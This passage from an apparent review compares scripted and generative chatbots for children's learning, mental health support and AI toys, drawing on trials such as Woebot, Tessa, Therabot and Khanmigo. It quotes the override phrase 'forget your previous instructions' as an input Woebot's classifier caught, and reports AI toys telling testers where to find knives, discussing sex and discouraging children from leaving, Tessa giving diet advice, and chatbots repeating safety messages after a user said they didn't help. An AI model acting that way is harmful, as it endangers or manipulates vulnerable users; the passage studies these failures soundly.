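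Figueiredo then compared the model with and without these instructions on 1,200 simulated exchanges. With them, the model asked about 250 times as many questions, and its replies were slightly closer to reference answers. The comparison mostly shows that the model followed its instruction to ask questions, which the other version did not have. No children took part, and Figueiredo did not measure safety. One of the sample prompts for first graders was to solve 2x + 3 = 7, which is too advanced for that grade.

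Developers could guarantee parts of the design without losing much by collecting the grade and mode with buttons, storing them in the program, and having ordinary code start the quiz. The model would still write the explanations. They could also reconsider the "friend" role, because nothing in the tree limits how attached a child becomes to an agent that plays a friend every evening.

### Free conversation within a topic

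The loosest bounded design lets a model write anything within a set subject, such as astronomy. The system prompt names the subject and explains how to decline other requests. Many designers would add a guardrail that redirects the conversation whenever a message or reply leaves the subject.

Tightening a topic limit blocks more harmless questions, such as whether astronauts believe in God, while loosening it makes it easier for a user to lead the model off topic, for example through a story set on Mars. Distress is particularly hard to handle. If a girl writes "Do astronauts get lonely? Everyone at school hates me", a loose system may explain life on a space station and ignore the rest, while a strict one may answer "Let's get back to the planets!" Any topic limit for children needs an exception for messages that show distress.

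Before release, a company can test only a sample of conversations. If testers run 3,000 realistic conversations and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. That could still mean up to 1,000 failures in a million conversations a day. The estimate applies only if the test conversations resemble what children write.

Researchers have rarely checked how well such protections work outside tests. A review by Saha and colleagues found that most safeguards for young people were only proposals. Researchers had built few of them and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of whether anyone was safer. A topic filter could recognize astronomy well in a test and still give the girl the wrong reply.

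### Does restricting the format make a model worse?

Restricting a model's output can make it worse at some tasks and better at others. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models of the time often did worse on reasoning problems when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter rules generally hurt more. Part of the problem was the order of the output. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't inform the answer. The restriction often helped when models had to choose from a fixed set of answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, became much better at choosing among 49 diagnoses. Selecting an approved reply is more like that task than like solving a maths problem.

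Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, blamed the original study's prompts, some of which told the model to use a tool without naming the tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tasks on one of the same models with clearer prompts, and structured answers scored one to four percentage points higher than unstructured ones. Kurt's company, .txt, develops software for structured output, so it had a stake in the result. But *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a separate review of the dispute, also found major flaws in the original study, though it agreed that structure can do harm.

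In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues gave the worry a theoretical basis by proving that a model can solve only a narrower class of problems when it is restricted to a finite set of outputs and has no room to reason first. Researchers have since tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues found that, for six models with publicly available weights, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and enforcement lowered it by 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format.

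Nguyen and colleagues, who proved that masking can't hurt under fixed conditions, also tested it on eleven models. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding consistently did at least as well as free decoding. Their scoring favored constrained decoding somewhat, because they counted an answer as wrong if software couldn't extract it, whereas Lee's team also accepted correct answers in a broken format.

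By contrast, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) reports that asking for JSON made little difference, but enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points on one model, 4.4 on another and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Three models are too few to settle the general question, but the range is a good reason for a company to test the exact model it plans to use.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the effect depends on how close a model is to its limits. On easy school maths, four models lost or gained at most four points with JSON. On 100 competition problems, the results varied widely:

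| Model | Short prompt, free reasoning | Detailed instructions, answer in prose | Detailed instructions, answer in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The middle column shows that longer instructions explain only part of the loss. Stronger models can lose accuracy too. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition.

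Haiku's collapse seems to contradict the findings of Lee's team, who saw no loss for the same model on competition maths. The results probably differ because Fan required a long form with many fields, while Lee's team asked for little more than reasoning and an answer. Haiku often ran out of space before completing Fan's form. A company that makes a small model fill in a long risk assessment before every reply should therefore expect problems, though a short list of categories is much less demanding.

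Most of these tests used maths and logic, so they are weak evidence of how well a model can comfort a child. Lee's team also tested writing, and five models' prose scored about 5 to 16 points lower when they had to write in LaTeX, a format for typesetting documents. Removing the markup before the text was judged barely changed the scores, so the writing itself had become worse. A script-guided model's replies might also get worse if it has to write them inside a complicated form.

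Designers can avoid much of the loss by letting a model reason freely before it has to follow the format. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had earlier done this in a single pass by restricting the output only after the model produced a trigger token. In a children's chatbot, the model could reason privately about a child's message before the software restricted it to returning the number of an approved reply. The child would see only replies that a person had read in advance, but might wait a little longer, and the list would still need to include a suitable reply.

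## Are scripted mental health chatbots safer or less useful than generative ones?

In 2018, when Woebot relied on prepared replies, it was one of the two apps that mishandled the BBC's test messages. Five years later its maker, Woebot Health, ran one of the few trials comparing scripted and generated replies within the same mental health app.

### Woebot with and without a language model

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by the company behind Woebot, a mental health chatbot. In October 2023 the company recruited 160 American adults and randomly assigned 81 to use a generative version of Woebot and 79 to use a scripted one for two weeks.

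Both versions of Woebot led users through the same steps, but a language model worded the replies in one, while people had written all the replies in the other. Woebot asked how the user felt, restated the problem and checked whether the restatement was right. Then it guided the user through an exercise for challenging negative thoughts. If the user was in a good mood, it instead asked what they were grateful for.

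| Average result | Generative | Scripted |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with Woebot at the end (out of 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems restated correctly | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

Users decided whether Woebot had restated a problem correctly, and reviewers only counted their answers. The scripted version restated 80 problems incorrectly and the generative version six, yet people liked the two about equally. Perhaps they didn't mind correcting a chatbot, or cared more about the exercises, which were the same in both versions. The trial was also too small to detect modest differences. Satisfaction varied so much from person to person that the true gap could be about two points in either direction.

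Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version was more efficient because it understood people better in fewer exchanges. Users may simply have found it less engaging. The company did not measure depression or anxiety, so the trial can't show which version helped people more.

Participants' expectations probably did not distort the comparison much. In the generative group, 66% correctly guessed which version they had, compared with 34% in the scripted group, which suggests that most people in both groups thought they were using the generative one.

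### The checks around Woebot's model

Woebot Health surrounded its model with guardrails:

1. One classifier looked for messages that expressed a clear intent to harm oneself or others, or that mentioned having recently done so. If it found one, the app offered a list of helplines and did not send the message to the language model.
2. Another classifier looked for messages that were off topic, including gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". The app steered these users back to the exercise.
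3. The app sent the remaining messages to the model with rules that clinicians had helped to write. The model was not to diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating a user's own words.
4. A filter from Microsoft, which hosted the model, checked both the prompt and the reply for categories such as hate, sexual content and self-harm.
5. The app checked that the reply had the required format and contained no banned words, and only then sent it.

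No participant interacted with the model directly. The trial therefore compares two kinds of restricted dialogue and provides little evidence about what would happen if a company gave patients open-ended chat.

It provides even less evidence about emergencies, because both versions answered the most alarming messages the same way, by offering helplines. About a quarter of the generative group and a sixth of the scripted group sent at least one message that the classifier flagged. The classifier's definition was also narrow, so a message like "Everyone would be better off without me", which states no clear intent, might have gone through to the model.

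After the trial, two staff members read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules on advice, diagnosis, offensive language and off-topic answers. They disliked four replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written words like "bien". The fourth went to someone who had said only that they felt "hungover". Woebot replied that this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories". That could be a bad thing to tell someone with a drinking problem, but it passed because no rule forbade it. The paper counts the Spanish replies as passes in its results but later calls them a "guardrail break".

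Even with no failures in 2,207 replies, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 740. The uncertainty is larger than that figure suggests, because the replies went to only 81 people. Woebot Health paid for the trial, and its employees ran it and judged the replies. The trial used models from 2023 or earlier, which wrote much worse than current ones. It excluded anyone who planned or intended to kill themselves, or who had attempted suicide in the past year.

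### How much of the script a model needs

Sun and colleagues tested a model with no script, which Woebot Health had left out. Fifteen people with training in clinical or health psychology first wrote 1,876 lines of dialogue to encourage people to be more physically active. The team built a rule-based chatbot from this script, then made three more with GPT-4o. The first got only a topic and an instruction to act as a psychotherapist. The second had extra training on the script, and the third received the relevant part of the script in its prompt at every turn.

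In a half-hour online session, 43 adults tried all four chatbots and rated each from 1 to 5. Software also counted how many of the experts' questions each chatbot asked.

| | Rule-based | Model without script | Model trained on script | Model with script in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' questions asked | 98.8% | 12.6% | 70.2% | 96.4% |
| Empathy | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 3.07 |
| Resemblance to motivational interviewing | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.31 | 3.74 |
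| Motivation to change | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.42 |

Without a script, the model clearly beat the rule-based chatbot only on empathy, by 0.44 standard deviations. With the script in its prompt, it did so by 0.52 standard deviations on empathy, 0.57 on resemblance to motivational interviewing and 0.51 on motivation. So letting the model write freely made it seem warmer than the rule-based chatbot, which one participant described as "more like a good lesson than a conversation". But people felt more motivated when the model also had the experts' questions to work through.

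The experts' script was expensive to write, so the team then tried using only its questions and general advice, which came to 704 lines, or 37.5% of the total. The model could paraphrase these lines, but it wrote freely only when reflecting back what a user had said. Sun and colleagues considered reflections less risky than questions or advice because reflections don't tell anyone what to do.

For ten days, 21 adults used the chatbots on their phones. Each spent five days with the rule-based chatbot and the other five with a model that had either the full script or the partial script. The two models got nearly the same ratings, with no difference larger than 0.16 standard deviations. On empathy, the partial-script model scored 0.94 standard deviations higher than the rule-based chatbot, and the full-script model scored 0.70 higher.

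The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real difference between the full and partial scripts. The team also didn't measure how much of the experts' time the shorter script saved. In a separate test, GPT-4 chose the same counselling strategy as human annotators for only 50% of statements in one set of conversations and 34% in another. Sun and colleagues reply that several strategies often suit the same moment, which is reasonable when someone is deciding whether to walk to work but less so when someone has just mentioned an overdose.

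None of the participants were patients, and coaching people to walk more carries little risk of serious harm. The studies therefore provide better evidence of usefulness than of safety.

### How Tessa came to give diet advice

Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, sent harmful replies, first from its script and later from a generative model. Psychologists adapted it from an online programme called Student Bodies, which had worked better when human moderators encouraged the users. Moderators were too expensive to provide for large numbers of people, so the team wrote a chatbot to do part of their job. The company X2AI, later known as Cass, provided the software.

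*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports on 2,409 people who tried the scripted version of Tessa. When Tessa asked users to list things that made them feel good about themselves, one wrote, "I hate my appearance, my personality sucks", and added that they had no friends and that their family did not like them. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" It also asked when users had felt best about their bodies. Someone replied, "When I was underweight and could see my bones", and Tessa called it "awesome" that they could recognize a moment of confidence.

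The psychologists had expected happier answers when they wrote those lines. After reading the transcripts, they replaced most of the praise with neutral sentences. They also used software that judged whether a message was positive, negative or unclear and chose a prepared reply to match. Reading the transcripts took up to 60 hours over six months. In the last 26,305 lines of user comments, which came after many of these changes, they found only a few minor errors. Scripts have the advantage that once a writer deletes a bad sentence, the chatbot can't send it again.

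*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, a 2023 paper, argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used AI to judge messages, and cites the "great qualities" reply as evidence. But the AI only chose among replies that people had written, and a script can produce a reply like that one without any AI. Chan and colleagues list using AI to judge messages as a remedy for such replies.

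Tessa, the scripted program, also did some good. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used Tessa or went on a waiting list. HMP Global Learning Network (2022) reports that concerns about weight and body image fell more among Tessa's users than among women on the waiting list after three and six months.

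In 2022, Cass added a feature that let Tessa generate new answers to questions. The following spring, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had funded Tessa's development, announced that it was closing its helpline and promoted Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, tried it. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder, though a doctor might give it to many other patients. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May 2023, less than a day after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots.

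The people involved disagree about the cause:

- **NEDA** blamed Cass. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar News, for *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".
- **Cass** said that the new feature was part of a systems upgrade and that NEDA's contract covered it.
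- **Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft**, who helped lead the team that designed Tessa, said that they had tested a version with only prewritten replies, because AI "isn't ready for this population".

Cass and Fitzsimmons-Craft also disagree about an earlier complaint. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, reported that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over a bag of chips. Cass's chief executive said this text came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. If Cass is right, Tessa's script contained bad diet advice before its generative model produced any, and someone had approved the wording.

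Whether NEDA or Cass is right about the contract, Tessa's users in 2023 were talking to a different product from the one in the trial. An organization that buys a scripted chatbot for safety needs a contract that forbids unapproved changes, and should test the chatbot again after every update.

NEDA had also changed the audience. The designers had meant Tessa for women at risk of an eating disorder and screened out those who already appeared to have one. People who contact an eating disorder helpline are much more likely to have one, so even the original script would have been risky as a replacement for the helpline. Thompson later said that NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could replace the helpline's human connection, but in March she had told volunteers that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, naming Tessa.

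### A generative therapist with staff watching

Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers who worked on Tessa's script, also led the development of Therabot, a much freer chatbot, at Dartmouth College. Users can type anything, and a language model composes the replies. The team trained the model on expert-written therapy dialogues but gave it no script, so Therabot is close to open-ended chat. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes Michael Heinz, who led the trial with Jacobson, on the risk: "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back".

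The Therabot trial included 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them got daily prompts to use the chatbot, and they could keep using it for another four. The other 104 were put on a waiting list. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting-list group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

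Therabot's benefit over waiting was substantial, though smaller than Dartmouth's headline figure of a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms. People tend to sign up for a trial when they feel bad, and many then improve anyway. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.93 points with Therabot and 4.22 without it, so people who were only waiting improved more than half as much. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside review, reports large effects on anxiety and weight concerns too. It also notes that participants knew which group they were in and that about 27% were already getting other treatment.

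Therabot's safety depended partly on people. The app offered a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line when it detected a danger such as suicidal thoughts. Staff also read every reply after Therabot sent it. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and contacted participants another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

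About 100 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in all. If Therabot answered each message once, staff had to correct about one reply in 2,000. At that rate, a sample the size of Woebot's would contain about one bad reply on average and have roughly a one in three chance of containing none. Woebot's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that its replies were safer than Therabot's, especially since the two teams judged replies by different rules.

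Patients also read a mistake before any correction reaches them. A popular service would need far more staff than a trial to find the mistakes. At the same rate, a service handling a million messages a day would need 500 corrections a day. Heinz said that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

Participants rated their alliance with Therabot, meaning their trust and sense of working together, about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. Jacobson had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". A strong alliance is usually a good sign in therapy, but it may also be the start of dependence. People bonded just as strongly with the scripted version of Woebot as with the generative version.

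### What users say about each kind

The best evidence here about teenagers comes from a small study of MYLO (Manage Your Life Online), a rule-based chatbot that only asks questions. If a user types that they feel nervous, it might ask, "What do you do when you feel nervous?" In *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gave MYLO to 24 Australians aged 16 to 24 for four weeks in late 2023. Half were 16 or 17.

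Users rated 37 of 90 conversations with MYLO unhelpful and 14 helpful. They complained that it repeated itself and asked about things they had just explained. But one 23-year-old liked the questions because they turned rumination into something productive. Among the 13 people who finished, distress about their main problem fell by about one standard deviation. Six of them improved by more than measurement error would explain, and nobody got worse by that much. But the study had no comparison group, and nearly half the participants dropped out.

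The team had tested an earlier version of MYLO in late 2022, when ChatGPT was just appearing. A year later, people found an improved version considerably more of a hindrance. Six of the 13 people interviewed compared it with generative chatbots, which no one had done in the first study. One had wanted to ask it for time-management strategies. Higher expectations probably explain some of the change, but the second study also lasted twice as long, which gave people more time to notice MYLO's repetition.

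One participant wrote that MYLO had made their problems worse because it offered no advice and could not hold a proper conversation. They had to turn to other people for help with both the original problem and their disappointment with MYLO.

Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people aged 17 to 60 who used generative chatbots such as Pi and ChatGPT for their mental health. Most said the chatbots had helped, and a few called the effect life-changing. A woman in China asked ChatGPT to play her father and forgive her for leaving home, a conversation she knew she would never have with him and one that no scriptwriter would have prepared. Generative chatbots can also let people down, sometimes because of their guardrails.

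But most of them had also run into safety messages. An 18-year-old said that being turned away felt like "you lost your last chance to talk to people". A 24-year-old told a chatbot that calling a crisis line hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept telling her to see a professional. Another user had begun avoiding anything that might trigger a warning. If many people do this, abrupt scripted messages could make it harder for a company to notice who is in danger.

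The interviews also include advice that is hard to judge from outside. A 17-year-old in Russia said that Pi had suggested breaking off completely with a group of friends who were mean, and was glad of the advice. It may have been good advice, but Pi had only the teenager's account, and the same suggestion could isolate someone who has had a bad week with decent friends. A Swiss user complained that the chatbot would "relentlessly support you and take your side". Siddals and colleagues interviewed only people who used these chatbots, so they probably missed many who had tried one and given up.

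### Comparing results across trials

Siddals and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many trials) that found generative chatbots better than rule-based ones at reducing psychological distress. They also cite other meta-analyses that found the effects of rule-based chatbots small and short-lived. These findings favour generative chatbots, but they are weaker evidence than a trial that randomly gives people one kind or the other, because researchers tested the two kinds on different people, at different times and against different alternatives.

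A chatbot's measured effect depends a lot on what the comparison group receives. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review of 14 studies, describes an early trial in which students who used Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who only received information about depression. The difference was about 0.44 standard deviations. Therabot's effect on anxiety was 0.84 standard deviations, but its comparison group received nothing for eight weeks. Reading about depression probably helps people more than waiting does, so Therabot might look better even if the two chatbots were equally good.

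The meta-analysis that favoured generative chatbots also came out before the Therabot trial and Woebot's comparison. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, an October 2026 review, calls for larger trials that compare chatbots with another active treatment. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) partly did this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, which randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot. Both chatbots generate their replies, so the trial can't show whether a scripted one would have done as well.

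### People at high risk

None of these trials randomly assigned people at high risk to open-ended chat or bounded dialogue, and several excluded such people. Woebot Health excluded people with suicidal plans, and the MYLO team excluded people with severe depression or frequent suicidal thoughts. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) excluded anyone who had thought about suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. Software flagged messages from ten of their 125 adult participants as possible signs of danger. Clinicians reviewed each case within two hours and decided that none needed a phone call. But a study of people chosen for low risk can't show how many real emergencies the software would miss.

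Excluding people in danger from tests of a new product is sensible, but it becomes a problem when a company cites the results to justify offering the product to everyone. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a 2025 review, found 20 studies of generative chatbots for emotional support or therapy. Sixteen targeted the general population, and only five focused on vulnerable or underserved groups.

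Researchers have tested a scripted chatbot for eating disorders on people at higher risk than those in Therabot's trial. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a rule-based chatbot for people aged 16 and over who were waiting for treatment. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, a July 2026 study of a similar chatbot, lists it among those that trials have found effective. The people in Therabot's eating disorder group were at risk but did not yet have an established disorder. A clinic choosing a chatbot for patients with anorexia would therefore have better evidence for a short, narrow script than for a generative model, though it would not know whether the generative model would work better.

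The teams behind both kinds of chatbot mostly agreed on how to help people in immediate danger. Woebot and MYLO pointed them to helplines, Therabot offered a crisis button and had staff ready, and Graupensperger and colleagues had clinicians on call. A trial could give two groups of higher-risk patients this same protection, with the only difference being whether their chatbot was scripted or generative. Until someone runs such a trial, a company has better grounds for investing in human crisis support than for assuming that either kind of chatbot can handle a crisis.

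### Why Woebot's closure proves little about scripts

Woebot Health closed its app at the end of June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed this largely to the cost and difficulty of getting authorization from the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices. So the closure isn't evidence that Woebot's scripts were harmful or useless. In the company's own trial, people liked the scripted version as much as the generative one. The closure also doesn't prove that users had left for ChatGPT, although some might have, given the complaints about MYLO.

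Woebot's closure shows that a cautious design and years of research aren't enough to keep a product available. Psychologists have to write and maintain the scripts, and a company that says its app treats depression may also have to pay for medical trials and regulatory review. Companies that sell general-purpose chatbots can avoid much of this expense by not claiming that their products treat anything, even though many people use them for support. Those chatbots were among the easiest replacements for Woebot's users to find when it closed.

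## What do children gain and lose when tutors, toys and story characters follow a guide?

Trials of therapy chatbots mostly depend on people reporting how they feel. Learning is easier to measure, because researchers can take the chatbot away and see what students can do without it. Schools have a reason besides safety to restrict chatbots, because a student who can get every homework answer by asking may never learn to work one out.

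### Hints or answers

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an unaided exam on very similar ones.

The classes differed only in the practice period. Some students had just their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window in which GPT-4 received the current problem and instructions to help as a tutor. A third group had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had longer instructions. For each problem, teachers supplied the correct solution, common mistakes and advice on responding to them. The instructions also required the model to give hints without giving away the answer.

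| Average score, adjusted for earlier grades | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor, the guided version, raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did about as well in the exam as students who had only a textbook. So the guided version prevented the harm but did not measurably increase learning. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

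The team published the final version in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The "guardrails" were instructions to the model that no software enforced, and students in both AI groups could type whatever they liked. The instructions changed two things at once, giving GPT Tutor the correct solutions and telling it to withhold them. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?"

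Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". If its mistakes had been the main problem, students should have done worst in the exam on the kinds of question it most often got wrong. The team found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, which made up most of the chatbot's mistakes. A third chatbot that had the solutions and gave them out freely would have been a better test. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so a company building a tutor today mainly has to decide whether the tutor should give answers.

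### Restricting the tutor or instructing the student

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reviews six experiments that each gave all learners the same AI tool but steered some, chosen at random, towards doing more of the thinking themselves. The steering raised scores on later tests in four of the six.

| How researchers steered learners | Effect on later tests, in standard deviations |
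|---|---|
| Tutor that withholds answers (the Turkish experiment) | +0.18 |
| Structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Tutor that guides students in steps | No clear difference from ChatGPT |
| Requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Written guidance, first experiment | +0.22 |
| Written guidance, second experiment | No rise in exam scores |

The last three experiments kept the chatbot the same and changed how students used it. Two of them worked, so a school may get some of the benefit of a guided tutor by telling students how to use an ordinary one. The second written guide reduced how often students pasted in whole questions, but that alone didn't improve their exam results.

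Open-ended chat doesn't always harm learning. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, when nobody had AI.

Most of the students who used the chatbot asked it for explanations. A few only had it write for them. Their essays were much better than those of students without AI in the first session, but slightly worse a week later. That group probably had fewer than ten people, so the size of the drop means little. The students were about 20 and had nothing else to do with the time they saved. A 13-year-old who wants to finish homework and go out to play might use the same chatbot differently.

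*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) looks at students learning to write mathematical proofs with two AI interfaces, one of them a chatbot. Students with earlier access got better homework marks but did not do significantly better in the next exam. Later, when students could choose how much to use the tools, those who used the chatbot more got lower exam scores. The paper recommends against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. This advice may be sensible, but students who doubted their ability used the chatbot more and might have done worse anyway.

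### Guided tutors in ordinary schools

Most trials in schools compare a guided tutor with normal teaching, so they can show whether the whole programme worked but not how much the restriction contributed.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students could type anything, but Khanmigo was set to ask guiding questions and withhold answers. The researchers randomly chose which grades would use it in daily remedial maths sessions, and the other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and software. The grades assigned to Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly the gain expected from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor, based on earlier research.

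Khanmigo may have added so little because students rarely talked to it. Nearly all tried it, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat, an education news site, also reported that some students went off topic or tried to make it give them the answers.

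The students had a free text box but used it much like a menu. Khan Academy's leaders concluded that many students struggle to put into words what they don't understand, and in 2026 they redesigned Khanmigo to start by itself during practice. Buttons such as "Show me a similar problem" or "I don't know how to start" could help these students more than an empty box does, and students would lose little if they could still type.

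Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger effect from a similar tutor. The trial included 1,763 students aged 13 and over in Sierra Leone, where half the classes used the Gemini chatbot's Guided Learning feature in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks. Those classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be between 0.03 and 0.49. Students typed freely, while 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and 2% gave direct solutions.

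The teachers probably explain some of the difference from Tennessee. They set each lesson's goals, wrote opening questions for Gemini, had students work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Students asked mainly for answers in only 5% of conversations, perhaps because a teacher was in the room and a classmate was sharing the screen. Stronger students gained the most, and a tutor that keeps asking questions is little help to a child who can't answer any of them. That is a drawback if a school buys a tutor to help students who have fallen behind.

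*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, describes a trial of the most restricted tutor, with 165 students at five British secondary schools. A human tutor checked every message the model drafted before the student saw it, and approved 76.4% of the drafts with no more than a character or two changed. Students taught this way learned at least as much as those who chatted with human tutors. Checking each message protects students nearly as well as using pre-approved text, and the replies can still fit the student. But a tutor has to be present for every conversation, and the trial doesn't show what would have happened if students had received the other 23.6% of drafts unedited.

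### Stories that ask prepared questions

Children too young to type can still answer questions aloud. In *Dialogue with a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension via Enhancing Engagement* (2022), education researcher Ying Xu and colleagues tested whether such questions help children understand a story. They randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from either an adult or a smart speaker, with or without questions along the way. The questions improved children's understanding, with similar benefits whether the speaker or the adult asked them. Children who were asked questions also talked more about the story and less about other things.

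Xu's team did something similar with *Elinor Wonders Why*, an American science cartoon for young children. *"Elinor's Talking to Me!"* (2022) describes episodes in which Elinor, a rabbit, asks the viewer a question, waits for a spoken answer and responds to it. Children who watched these episodes did better on a science test immediately afterwards than children who watched the broadcast version.

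Elinor can use prepared questions and replies because her writers know what she has just asked. If she asks why a bird has a thin beak, most four-year-olds will mention food, guess something else or say nothing, and the writers can prepare for each case. A child who replies that her grandmother has a bird will get a less satisfying answer. Both studies used a story without questions for comparison, so they don't show whether a model that could talk about the grandmother's bird would teach more or lead the child away from the lesson.

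Children can also lose interest in prepared dialogue. Figueiredo cites an experiment in which a physical learning companion gave children guided tasks. The children stayed interested while the content varied, but were less interested when a later task reused the same interface with little new content. Figueiredo's own conversation tree for homework was tested with simulated children, so it has no learning results.

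### What AI toys have said to testers

AI toys are teddy bears, small robots and similar toys with a built-in chatbot that children talk to aloud. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) reports that nearly half of the parents surveyed had bought or considered buying one, and that many hoped it would help their children learn or behave well.

Companies market AI toys for children aged 3 to 12, and these toys often run on the same kinds of models as chatbots for adults. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has tested them since 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four: the teddy bear Kumma, the toy rocket Grok, Robot MINI and Miko 3. Some of the toys told testers where a child could find matches or knives. One discussed sex at length and introduced ideas the testers had not mentioned. When testers said they had to go, two of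 the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

PIRG tested more toys that December, including the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. A conversation that began with *Peppa Pig* and *The Lion King* moved within twenty minutes to a definition of "kink" and tips on choosing a safe word, even though the testers didn't use prompts designed to trick the toy.

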